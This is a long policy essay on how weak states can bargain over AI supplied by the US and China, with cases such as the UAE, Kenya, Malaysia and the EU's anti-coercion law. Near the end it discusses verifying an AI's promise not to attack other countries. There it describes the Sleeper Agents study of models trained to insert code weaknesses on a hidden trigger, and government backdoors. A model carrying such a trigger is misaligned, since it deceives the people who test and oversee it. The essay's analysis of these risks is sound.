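But Americans would control most of the computing power in Abu Dhabi. If G42 gets a fifth of 500,000 chips a year, other companies get the remaining 400,000. The White House adviser David Sacks said American cloud companies would own and operate the "vast majority" of the chips. Washington could order those companies to immediately stop serving Emirati customers. G42's own chips would keep running, but the company would eventually need American replacements. Emirati officials have also reportedly promised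 that American investors will own most of G42, which would make it easier for Washington to give the company orders.

The UAE has therefore become better at persuading Washington but less able to refuse its demands on AI. Its money would help it survive a break with the United States, which is less likely because the UAE is useful to Washington. But a later administration could reverse the July rule, and by then the UAE may have built much of its economy around American chips. Siding with the United States also did not protect the country from Iran, which struck American data centres there in March.

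### Kenya

Kenya has about five times the UAE's population but less than a twentieth of its income per person. Kenya can offer renewable electricity, a growing market and its citizens' data.

In May 2024, Microsoft and G42 announced a $1 billion package for Kenya. Its main project was a geothermal-powered data centre at Olkaria that would run Microsoft's cloud. The companies also promised training and AI models in Swahili and English. The centre would start at about 100 megawatts and might grow to a gigawatt. At full size, it would need power equal to more than 40 percent of Kenya's peak demand, which is about 2.4 gigawatts.

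By 2026, Kenya's data centre project had reportedly stalled because the companies wanted the government to commit to paying for a set amount of computing capacity every year. That commitment would leave Kenya with much of the risk if too few customers came. The UAE can invest its own money in a data centre and take a share of the profits, but Kenya would owe the payments while foreigners owned the machines.

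Kenya also buys from China. Huawei built a national data centre at Konza, a planned technology city near Nairobi, under a 2019 agreement for about $170 million with Chinese finance. Using companies from both countries gives Kenya some protection if one leaves. It also gives Kenya two sets of foreign obligations, and the government cannot easily move a service from one system to the other.

In a separate agreement on 4 December 2025, the United States promised Kenya up to $1.6 billion for health care over five years, and Kenya promised to spend $850 million of its own. Kenya also agreed to share health data with the United States. Kenyan officials said the shared data would include only anonymous, combined figures.

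A week later, the High Court in Nairobi suspended the data-sharing part after a consumer group argued that it threatened patients' privacy. Senator Okiya Omtatah brought a separate case, arguing that the government had made the agreement without properly involving parliament and the public. The agreement was about health, not AI, but large collections of medical records are valuable for training AI, and a country that gives them away has less to bargain with later.

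The case shows that a court can protect a country's right to decide for itself even when its government is keen to sign, but it cannot shield the country from the consequences of refusing. In February 2026, Zimbabwe broke off talks on a similar American agreement, worth $367 million, because it objected to the terms on data and biological samples. The American ambassador responded that the United States would wind down its health aid there. Zimbabwe kept control of its data, but patients who relied on American-funded treatment faced losing that aid.

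### What Washington and Beijing offer now

The United States wants other countries to buy a complete set of American AI products, from chips and cloud services to models and applications. Its export programme promotes these packages and offers help with financing. In 2026 the Peace Corps, which sends American volunteers abroad, announced a "Tech Corps" to help countries use the technology. The volunteers could be useful to governments that lack trained staff, though their postings are temporary.

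A state can easily buy a complete package but will find it hard to stop using it. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, argues that Washington cannot expect to sell such a package if it withholds its best models from all foreigners, as it did in June. Kerry, a former acting commerce secretary, compares the damage with the distrust that followed Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations about American spying.

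By July 2026, 24 governments had backed the declaration of Pax Silica, the American-led coalition on AI supply chains. In November, the United States and a smaller group of partners agreed to set up five working groups on protecting sensitive technology. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* reports that the agreement imposes no immediate trade restrictions. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* says the agreement concerns risks involving China. Joining may help a country get American investment, but it could make staying neutral harder if restrictions follow.

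China aims its offer more openly at poorer countries. On 17 June 2026, five days after the American order against Anthropic, the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, said Beijing was speeding up work on a global AI cooperation organisation and invited every country to join. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) describes the cheap or free models that China offers alongside the organisation.

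Chinese companies, often with state financing, also sell police forces cameras, facial recognition and the software that connects them. Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* imagines a Latin American city that buys such a system on credit from a Chinese or Western supplier. Years later, when residents ask how the software decides who is a risk, officials reply that the code is a trade secret. The city could cancel the contract, but doing so would put its loan, technical support and updates at risk.

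A weak state's obligations depend more on what it accepts than on which of the two powers supplies it. A ministry that downloads a free Chinese model and runs it itself takes on few obligations to Beijing, but buying a data centre or police network on credit from either country creates many. A weak state should therefore try to accept the useful parts of each offer without the rest.

### Who counts as a "trusted partner"?

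While the June order was in force, G7 leaders discussed letting a limited number of "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, use the restricted American models (Rose, Rinke and Payne, *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models*, 2026). Their closing statement promised closer cooperation on AI (B.T., *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens*, 2026), but the G7 cannot require Washington to give anyone access.

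The United States lifted the order two weeks later, which made the scheme's original purpose less urgent. But the scheme still influences who gets the most capable models first, especially those that are good at hacking.

| Who | Access reported in 2026 |
|---|---|
| American companies and agencies | Selected ones had Anthropic's Mythos, and some could use other new models before release |
| Britain | Could test Mythos early; in September the White House asked companies to let American officials review new models first, then dropped the request in October |
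| European Union | Had a specialised OpenAI model for computer security in July, but was still negotiating for Mythos |
| Organisations in more than 15 other countries | Anthropic planned to give 150 more organisations access to Mythos |
| Weak states' governments | No public list names any |

*US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the Europeans' frustration at having to wait. *Trump puts allies on notice* (Axios, 2026) gives the figures for Anthropic's expansion and reports that the Commerce Department can withdraw access again. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) and *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), which cites the *Telegraph*, report the British dispute. If Britain, one of America's closest allies, can lose and regain its place within weeks, a weak state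 could hardly rely on having one.

The White House finished a framework for testing new models in August but decided not to publish it, so nobody outside the process knows the rules. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that it was unclear who would count as a trusted partner or whether any foreign government could. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said in mid-October that it was still unclear whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

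The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that secret rules let a president reward friends and punish enemies. The think tank, a critic of the administration, is mainly worried about American politics. A foreign government would face the same problem, since it could lose access over an unrelated quarrel and never learn why.

### When rivalry gives a weak state leverage

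People often say that competition between Washington and Beijing gives the countries in between more power. This is true only if the rival's product is good enough, switching is cheap and neither power punishes neutrality. As in Clayton and colleagues' model, a supplier can demand at most what its customer would lose by leaving, and the three conditions together set that limit:

most a supplier can demand = value of its service − (value of the rival's service − cost of switching − punishment for switching)

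Suppose an American service is worth 100 to a government and a Chinese one is worth 90.

| Situation | Most the American side can demand |
|---|---|
| There is no Chinese service | 100 |
| The government has not yet chosen a supplier | 10 |
| It already uses the American service, and switching would cost 30 | 40 |
| Washington would also impose a punishment worth 25 | 65 |

The government has the most leverage before it signs its first contract. After that, every form and training course designed for one supplier makes switching harder. This is a good reason to settle the terms for leaving before signing, including who keeps the data and in what format.

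A weak state can often meet the first two conditions for AI models, because it can download Chinese ones, but it can rarely meet them for chips, because Huawei has few to sell.

Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, calls South Korea, Singapore and India "technological swing states". Such countries can delay commitments, side with a power on only some issues, or help rivals agree on rules. For example, they might certify AI systems that neither Washington nor Beijing trusts the other to check. But Tran limits the term to middle powers with technical capacity and room to manoeuvre, so it does not follow that Kenya or Fiji would have the same influence.

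Singapore has managed to deal with both the United States and China. RSIS's *The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States* (2025) reports that Amazon is investing another S$12 billion there by 2028, while Alibaba and Huawei also run AI projects there. Companies from both powers want Singapore's cables, data centres and engineers. A poorer country would have less to offer, so the powers would have less reason to tolerate its neutrality.

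### Djibouti and Malaysia

Djibouti shows that a poor state can sometimes balance between two great powers. It has only about a million people, but it lies beside the strait that connects the Red Sea to the Gulf of Aden. It signed a defence agreement with China in February 2014. That May, the United States agreed to pay about $63 million a year for its military base there, up from about $38 million. China opened a base in Djibouti in 2017, and the United States kept its own.

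The timing suggests, but does not prove, that Chinese interest helped Djibouti get the higher rent. Djibouti was also selling something neither power could find elsewhere, while most weak states are in the worse position of buying AI. Djibouti still got into trouble despite good relations with both powers, because it borrowed heavily from China and later struggled to repay.

Malaysia had less room to maneuver on AI chips. On 19 May 2025, a deputy minister announced that the country would use 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend processors in a national AI project. Days earlier, the US Commerce Department had warned that using these chips anywhere in the world could break American export rules. The deputy minister's office withdrew the remarks about Huawei the next day without explanation, and the trade ministry said the government had not developed the project.

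No public evidence shows that Washington threatened Malaysia directly. It may not have needed to, because Malaysia was attracting billions of dollars of investment in data centres that would run on Nvidia chips, and 3,000 Huawei processors were not worth risking that investment. The American warning restricted Malaysia's choice of chips much more than its choice of software, since Malaysian companies could still download Chinese models.

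China punishes countries too. After Lithuania let Taiwan open an office with "Taiwanese" in its name in 2021, China blocked Lithuanian goods and pressed international companies to stop using Lithuanian parts. Lithuania let the office stay open and keep its name. Only about 1 percent of Lithuania's exports had gone directly to China, and it belonged to the EU, which brought a case against China at the World Trade Organization.

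## Alliances, pooled capacity and common rules

Lithuania could withstand China's anger partly because it belonged to the EU. Most weak states belong to no such bloc, but they could still share computers and models, bargain as a group, help one another resist pressure, or agree on common rules. The table briefly answers the same four questions about each option.

| Joint action | What does the group control? | Can a power buy off a member? | Do weak states get a vote? | Could dependence just move to a regional leader? |
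|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing computers and models | The machines, but not the supply of chips | Yes, with chips or cheaper services | Often only if they pay | Yes, to the host or main funder |
| Bargaining together | Minerals, equipment or a large market | Easily, since a member that breaks ranks gains the others' sales | Usually, but the largest seller or buyer matters most | Yes |
| Mutual aid against coercion | Access to the members' market, or a common fund | Yes, and a few members may be enough to block action | Only inside the group | To some extent |
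| Common rules | Nothing physical | Yes, though one defection does less damage | Yes at the United Nations, rarely elsewhere | Hardly |

### Galileo, Europe's answer to GPS

Europe has already built its own alternative to one American service, GPS. The EU approved the system, Galileo, in 2002, and the Pentagon objected that it might interfere with American military signals. The two sides settled in 2004, and Europe changed Galileo's open signal so that American forces could jam it in a war zone without jamming their own signals.

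Paying for Galileo took longer. The plan relied on private companies for about two thirds of the cost, but the negotiations collapsed, and in 2007 the EU agreed to pay the full cost, partly with unspent farm subsidies. Galileo was due in 2008 but didn't begin even limited service until December 2016, by which time it had cost about €10 billion. Britain helped build it but lost its right to use the encrypted government signal when it left the EU.

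Galileo was still useful after an eight-year delay because people needed much the same thing from a navigation satellite in 2016 as in 2008. A group of countries that planned a frontier AI model for 2028 and delivered it in 2036 would have wasted its money, because newer models would have surpassed it by then.

Galileo's signal and open-weight models are easy to share, because one more user costs the provider almost nothing. Computers are harder to share, because a German laboratory has to wait for a processor while a Moldovan ministry is using it.

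### Shared computers in Europe, Canada and Japan

The EU and its partners already share supercomputers through the EuroHPC programme, which Canada joined in October 2026. The programme has 14 supercomputers, 10 quantum computers and 19 "AI factories", which offer AI developers computing time and help, according to *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities* (McLauchlan, 2026). Canadian researchers and businesses can now apply to use JUPITER, a German machine with about 24,000 Nvidia processors. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called this "a compute power no one can build alone". But Woodward and Rogoyski report that one American company, SpaceXAI, has about 550,000 processors in a single cluster.

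Researchers must apply for time on these machines and wait their turn, which suits universities better than government services such as tax collection. Canada and the EU also plan a direct cable between them, because roughly 80 percent of Canada's internet traffic passes through the United States.

Some weaker states belong to EuroHPC, the European supercomputing partnership. In October 2025 it chose Moldova, North Macedonia and Serbia, among others, to host small centres that help local users reach its larger machines. But voting power over buying and running those machines depends largely on who pays for them, so Moldova has little control over the machines it can use.

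The EU's next step is the "gigafactory", a data centre with about 100,000 processors. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven. According to Brookings, the sites would get up to €10 billion in public money and at least €20 billion from investors, and the first would open around mid-2028. That averages a little over €4 billion per site, roughly what one frontier cluster cost in 2026. If all goes well, the EU will have seven clusters as large as those the leading companies were using two years earlier.

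Japan has a narrower project in Noetra, which has investment from 44 companies and organisations and is developing models for robots and factories. Brookings suggests that Europe and South Korea build a coalition around it, in which members get access in proportion to their contributions and large decisions need a supermajority, so that no single member can block them. It argues that the coalition should copy Airbus, which had its own capital, customers with binding orders and responsibility for delivering aircraft, whereas Gaia-X had none of these.

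That rule would leave out most weak states, unless they could contribute something like cheap electricity. The members would still depend on the United States for chips, since Noetra plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors.

### Pools among weaker states

In April 2025, African governments meeting in Kigali endorsed a declaration that called for shared computing and proposed a $60 billion AI fund. The money would come from governments, companies and donors, but the declaration did not oblige anyone to pay. Cassava Technologies, a private company, had a more concrete plan. It announced that year that it would install Nvidia processors in South Africa and later in Nigeria, Kenya, Egypt and Morocco. A ministry in Malawi could rent them, but as a customer it would have no vote on how they were run.

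Singapore pays for SEA-LION, a set of language models for Southeast Asia, and publishes the weights. This is a mild form of dependence on a regional leader, because Laos can keep its copy whatever happens, but Singapore decides which languages to improve next. Woodward and Rogoyski describe another arrangement, a supercomputer in India with Emirati money and American chips. India hosts the machine but needs the Emirati government's goodwill for money and the American government's for parts.

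Very small countries would save a lot of money by sharing a computing cluster. A 64-processor cluster of the kind Kimi K3 needs would cost about $1 million a year in hardware and electricity, or $100,000 each if ten Pacific governments split it. Sharing staff would help even more, because a joint team of ten could watch the servers day and night, which one person working alone in each country could not do.

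A host government can disrupt an institution it shares with its neighbours, as Fiji did with the University of the South Pacific. Twelve governments own the university, which has its main campus in Fiji. In February 2021, Fiji deported the vice-chancellor, Pal Ahluwalia, who had accused earlier managers of misusing money. It also withheld its grant. The other governments kept Ahluwalia in the job, and he ran the university from Nauru and then Samoa until a new Fijian government let him return. Their votes were enough to protect him because he could work from another island. Servers in Suva would be harder to move, so a shared Pacific computing system would need a working copy in a second country.

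### Why oil producers took decades to win control

Oil is the best-known case of weaker states taking control of something that great powers needed. Iran made an early attempt in 1951, when it nationalised the British company that ran its oil industry. Britain organised a boycott, and oil companies pumped more in Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Iraq to replace what Iran had sold. Iran's exports almost stopped, and in 1953 Britain and the United States helped overthrow its prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh. Iran's neighbours had similar grievances against the oil companies, but they earned more because Iran had lost its customers.

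Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela founded the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) in 1960. Two years later, the UN General Assembly declared that peoples have permanent sovereignty over their natural resources, a principle that governments then used to defend nationalisation. Neither step immediately gave the producing countries control over their oil, because the world had plenty of spare oil in the 1960s and foreign companies knew how to find, refine and sell it.

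By the early 1970s, rising demand had used up most of the spare capacity. In 1970 Libya put pressure on Occidental, an American company that relied on Libya for nearly all the oil it sold abroad and could not hold out as a larger company might have. Occidental gave way, and other producing countries demanded better terms too. Most of the big producing countries nationalised their oil during the decade, and Saudi Arabia finished buying out its American partners in 1980, 29 years after Iran's attempt.

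Ownership still did not bring full control. Yew and colleagues note that foreign companies had mostly trained local workers to operate particular machines, while engineering and research stayed abroad. They see a similar risk in AI training programmes that teach people one supplier's tools. Nvidia, for example, publishes its NeMo software openly, but the licence businesses need to use it in production starts at $4,500 per processor per year.

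### Bargaining with minerals, machines, data and markets

A mineral embargo puts much less pressure on AI companies, and much later, than an oil embargo puts on refineries, which soon have to close without crude. Data centres can run without new minerals until their machines wear out. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, which mines about 70 percent of the world's cobalt, halted exports in February 2025 and replaced the ban with quotas in October. The price more than doubled, which showed the country's market power, but nobody lost access to AI, and battery makers gained another reason to use designs without cobalt.

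Chipmaking supplies offer more leverage, though using that leverage tends to weaken it. In 2019, Japan restricted sales of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, which responded by developing its own suppliers. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, uses the case to argue for small groups in which each country makes something the others need, so that no member could cut off the rest without hurting itself. Light-based parts for AI chips, for instance, depend on specialised companies in France, Israel, Sweden and the United States.

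Such a group might be stable, but weak states would struggle to qualify. Vietnam, which already has a large manufacturing industry, hopes to raise its share of chip packaging and testing from 1 to 8 percent in ten years. Even at 8 percent, its customers could get most of what they needed elsewhere.

Data is a weak basis for bargaining when many countries can supply it. Yew and colleagues report that the American company Scale AI paid people $21.55 an hour to label German data and $1.43 for Telugu, an Indian language with tens of millions of speakers. The company also cut whole countries off from its platform overnight. Refusing such terms would work only if nearly everyone who does this work refused together.

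Great powers can also discourage countries from joining a rival group. China launched its AI cooperation organisation in July 2026 with 29 founding members. One of them, Kazakhstan, had also signed up to the American-led Pax Silica. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to 35 governments, which said that a country in Pax Silica could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter. The wording does not mention China, and Brookings points out that it could apply equally to an independent group of middle powers.

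Weak states may do better as buyers than as sellers. Since the late 1970s, the Pan American Health Organization has run a fund that buys vaccines for countries in the Americas, and a small island pays the same price as Brazil. A similar fund could buy AI services. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that dependent states ask for published criteria for any restriction, advance consultation and a remedy if they lose access. A supplier that would ignore Fiji alone might accept such terms to keep thirty governments as customers, but it could not promise to disobey an order from the US government.

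A buyers' fund also has to avoid relying on one supplier. COVAX, the global scheme to supply Covid vaccines to poorer countries, depended heavily on a single Indian manufacturer. India restricted exports in March 2021 to vaccinate its own people, and COVAX fell far behind its targets.

### The EU's anti-coercion instrument

EU members can defend one another against economic pressure under *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a law that Lithuania's dispute with China did much to prompt. It applies when a foreign state uses or threatens measures affecting trade or investment to make the EU or a member change a decision. The EU can then restrict that state's access to its market.

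| Step | Who acts | Normal limit |
|---|---|---|
| Examine the foreign measure | The Commission | 4 months |
| Decide whether it is coercion | The member governments, by qualified majority | 8 to 10 weeks |
| Talk to the foreign state and assess whether to respond | The Commission | 6 months |
| Put countermeasures into effect | The Commission, with a committee of member states | 3 months |

If every step took the full time, the process would last about 15 months. The EU can move faster, but the American order against Anthropic's models lasted only 18 days.

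The main obstacle is the qualified majority vote. The German Marshall Fund's *The EU’s Anti Coercion Instrument* explains that this requires 55 percent of the members, representing 65 percent of the EU's population. Lithuania, for example, needs at least 14 other governments to vote with it. GTPO's *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion* examined 27 cases of pressure on EU members since 2016. The countries under pressure never had enough votes by themselves, and the broadest case involved only seven of them. A foreign power can therefore target a few members and leave the others with little reason to risk retaliation.

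The EU had not used its Anti-Coercion Instrument by early October 2026, according to the Chinese news site 中华网. It had a strong case for doing so in January, when President Trump threatened eight European countries, six of them EU members, with tariffs until the United States had a deal to buy Greenland. The tariffs would start at 10 percent and rise to 25 percent in June. Fortune (2026) reports that French President Emmanuel Macron wanted to use the instrument, but Associated Press (2026) found most of the 27 EU governments sceptical. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, argued that even starting the procedure would show unity, and that failing to start it would also send a signal.

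Trump withdrew the threat within days. The possibility of European retaliation may have contributed, but he had also been negotiating with NATO, and financial markets had fallen. In *Europe needs new trade tools*, Zurstrassen and Schaupp (2026) conclude that Europe already has the legal tool it needs against coercion but lacks the political will to use it.

A different voting rule might help. GTPO proposes that the Commission decide whether coercion has occurred, while governments keep control over the response. The Commission is drafting a separate tool that would put tariffs on some products when China supplies more than 40 percent of the EU's imports. According to 凤凰网, it could take effect unless a qualified majority objected, so hesitant governments could no longer stop it by doing nothing.

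The instrument would have been little use in June 2026. It covers only measures that aim to change a decision by the EU or one of its members, and Washington had demanded nothing from Europe when it cut off Anthropic's models. It also does not protect countries outside the EU. The Commission must consult or cooperate with other affected countries, but it does not have to take countermeasures on their behalf. Wolf's *EU Anti-Coercion Trade Governance* recommends coordinating with close trading partners, which would probably help Japan sooner than Fiji.

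Weak states could instead insure one another. Since 2007, Caribbean governments have paid into a joint fund that sends money to members within two weeks of a severe hurricane or earthquake. A similar fund could pay for emergency computing when a member loses its supplier. This would work for a cut-off aimed at one country, but an order like the one in June would affect every member on the same day, and most would be looking for the same replacements.

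### Common rules and who has signed them

Singapore founded the Forum of Small States at the UN in 1992 for countries with fewer than ten million people. Its 108 members are enough to form a majority in the General Assembly, which takes 97 votes when all 193 UN members vote. But the forum is informal and does not vote as a bloc, and a General Assembly majority cannot give orders to an AI company. According to Yew and colleagues, the AI playbook that Singapore and Rwanda produced for the forum in 2024 advises small states to combine their demand and talent.

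Three broader initiatives appeared in November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global agreement on AI oversight within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). Governments and companies agreed to the Paris Call (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*). British Prime Minister Andy Burnham set out a plan in a government statement, *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

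| Initiative | Who is involved | What it covers | What binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI playbook, 2024 | Singapore and Rwanda wrote it for the forum's members | Advice and examples | Nothing |
| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents | Promises without deadlines or common risk limits |
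| UN framework, proposed 23 November 2026 | Guterres wants every country to take part | Managing AI risks, with independent oversight | Nothing yet |
| Manchester Compact, proposed 30 November 2026 | Britain will seek it through the G20 in 2027 | Human control, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use | Nothing yet |

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call. The Manchester Compact might reach further because the G20 includes both producer states, but the G20 works by consensus, so either could block it. The African Union has had a seat in the G20 since 2023, which gives African states an indirect voice that Fiji lacks.

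The UN is the only one of these forums where all weak states could vote on the rules, but the United States has resisted giving it power over AI. In September 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Canada prefers coalitions on particular issues, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook*.

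Weak states have occasionally changed rules that great powers cared about. In the 1940s and 1950s, Chile, Peru and Ecuador claimed the sea out to 200 nautical miles. A version of that claim is now general law, partly because coastal states could arrest foreign boats and partly because the naval powers wanted guarantees of free passage in return. By contrast, the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons received 122 votes, but no nuclear-armed state has joined, and its supporters have nothing those states want badly enough to disarm. So far, weak states' position on AI is closer to that of the nuclear ban's supporters.

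As described so far, none of the three November initiatives would require a producer state to give notice before cutting off another country's hospitals or tax office. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend international rules on continued access, with emergency exceptions for defenders. Such rules would burden a producer state less than a limit on AI development, so weak states could reasonably request them first.

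### Forethought's two-stage proposal

Forethought considers a much more extreme future. It assumes that American companies will probably develop superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost everything, and that this could give the United States as much as 99 percent of world output. Its plan is meant for democracies with some influence over AI, such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

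In the first stage, these countries try to stay rich and strong while AI improves. They insist on buying frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, with comparable access for their armed forces. Forethought thinks this could be enough, because a South Korean shipyard that uses AI still owns its dock and machines, and competition among AI companies may let the shipyard keep most of the extra profit.

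To secure this access, Forethought suggests that middle powers host data centres in return for guarantees, invest in AI companies, support American foreign policy and use a lot of AI, so that cutting them off would be expensive. Forethought also suggests that they be ready to turn to China, and to sell it chips and chipmaking equipment instead, if Washington refuses. Much later, they might demand the ability to destroy American data centres if the United States broke the deal.

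The advice to use more AI could backfire for a small customer, because its own losses from a cut-off would grow far more than the supplier's. Japan and Taiwan would find it hard to threaten to side with China while they rely on American forces for protection from it. Washington would see a foreign ability to destroy data centres on American soil as preparation for war, and Fiji could not make that threat or any of the others.

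The second stage is a fallback in case the United States becomes dominant anyway. Middle powers would demand that it build superintelligence that refuses to attack other countries or otherwise interfere with their sovereignty. The United States could still become much richer than everyone else, but it could not use its AI to conquer them.

### Could outsiders check the promise?

Inspectors would first need a clear rule. An AI could easily recognise an order to plan an invasion, but it would be harder to say whether sanctions, a cut-off of cloud services or secret support for a candidate counted as interference. An official could also split a forbidden operation into tasks that each looked harmless.

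Inspectors would then have to establish that the AI follows the rule. They could read its training instructions and test it with thousands of requests, but a model can behave differently when a hidden trigger appears. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. A government that wanted a secret exception to the rule could try something similar.

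Even if inspectors could test one model perfectly, they would still face the hardest part, which is confirming that the armed forces used that model and had no other, and that nobody could retrain or replace it. They might monitor the large data centres needed to train a rival model, which are hard to hide because they use so much power. But a copy of a model's weights fits on a portable disk, and changing a trained model takes much less computing than making a new one.

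Forethought acknowledges that the promise would hold under any future president only if the United States were unable to override the AI, even by passing new laws or sending soldiers to destroy the machines. It compares checking this to working out "who would win this civil war". It expects any handover to be gradual, with no clear moment when people lose the power to reverse it.

That permanence is also dangerous. If the AI had faulty goals or misread the rule, nobody could correct it. A version that people could override would be safer in this respect, but a later government could also switch off the protection.

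### Why a leading power might agree

The optimistic argument is that the United States would give up little it wants. It has no great need to conquer Japan, and in return it would get chips, trade and allies with less reason to threaten its data centres. In Clayton and colleagues' model of economic coercion, a dominant power can gain by binding itself if other states would otherwise leave its system, which supports part of this argument.

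But leaders rarely give up an option permanently, even one they do not plan to use. The United States would fear that China might build an AI with no such limit, and it would want exceptions for defending itself and its allies. Each exception would give a future government a way to justify an attack. Written assurances alone have a poor record. In 1994, Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders when Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, but Russia seized Crimea 20 years later.

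Middle powers have the most leverage while American companies still need their equipment and chips, but most governments would not take the danger seriously until later. Forethought therefore recommends smaller demands now, such as access to the rules that govern powerful models in the American government and a requirement that military AI obey international law. It concedes that helping middle powers stay strong could make war more likely and intensify the race to build dangerous technology.

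Weak states would give up little by supporting those smaller demands, but they should pay attention to the wording. A rule against attacking any recognised state would protect Fiji as well as Japan. If the rule covered only the middle powers that negotiated it, a dominant United States would remain free to use its AI against everyone else.
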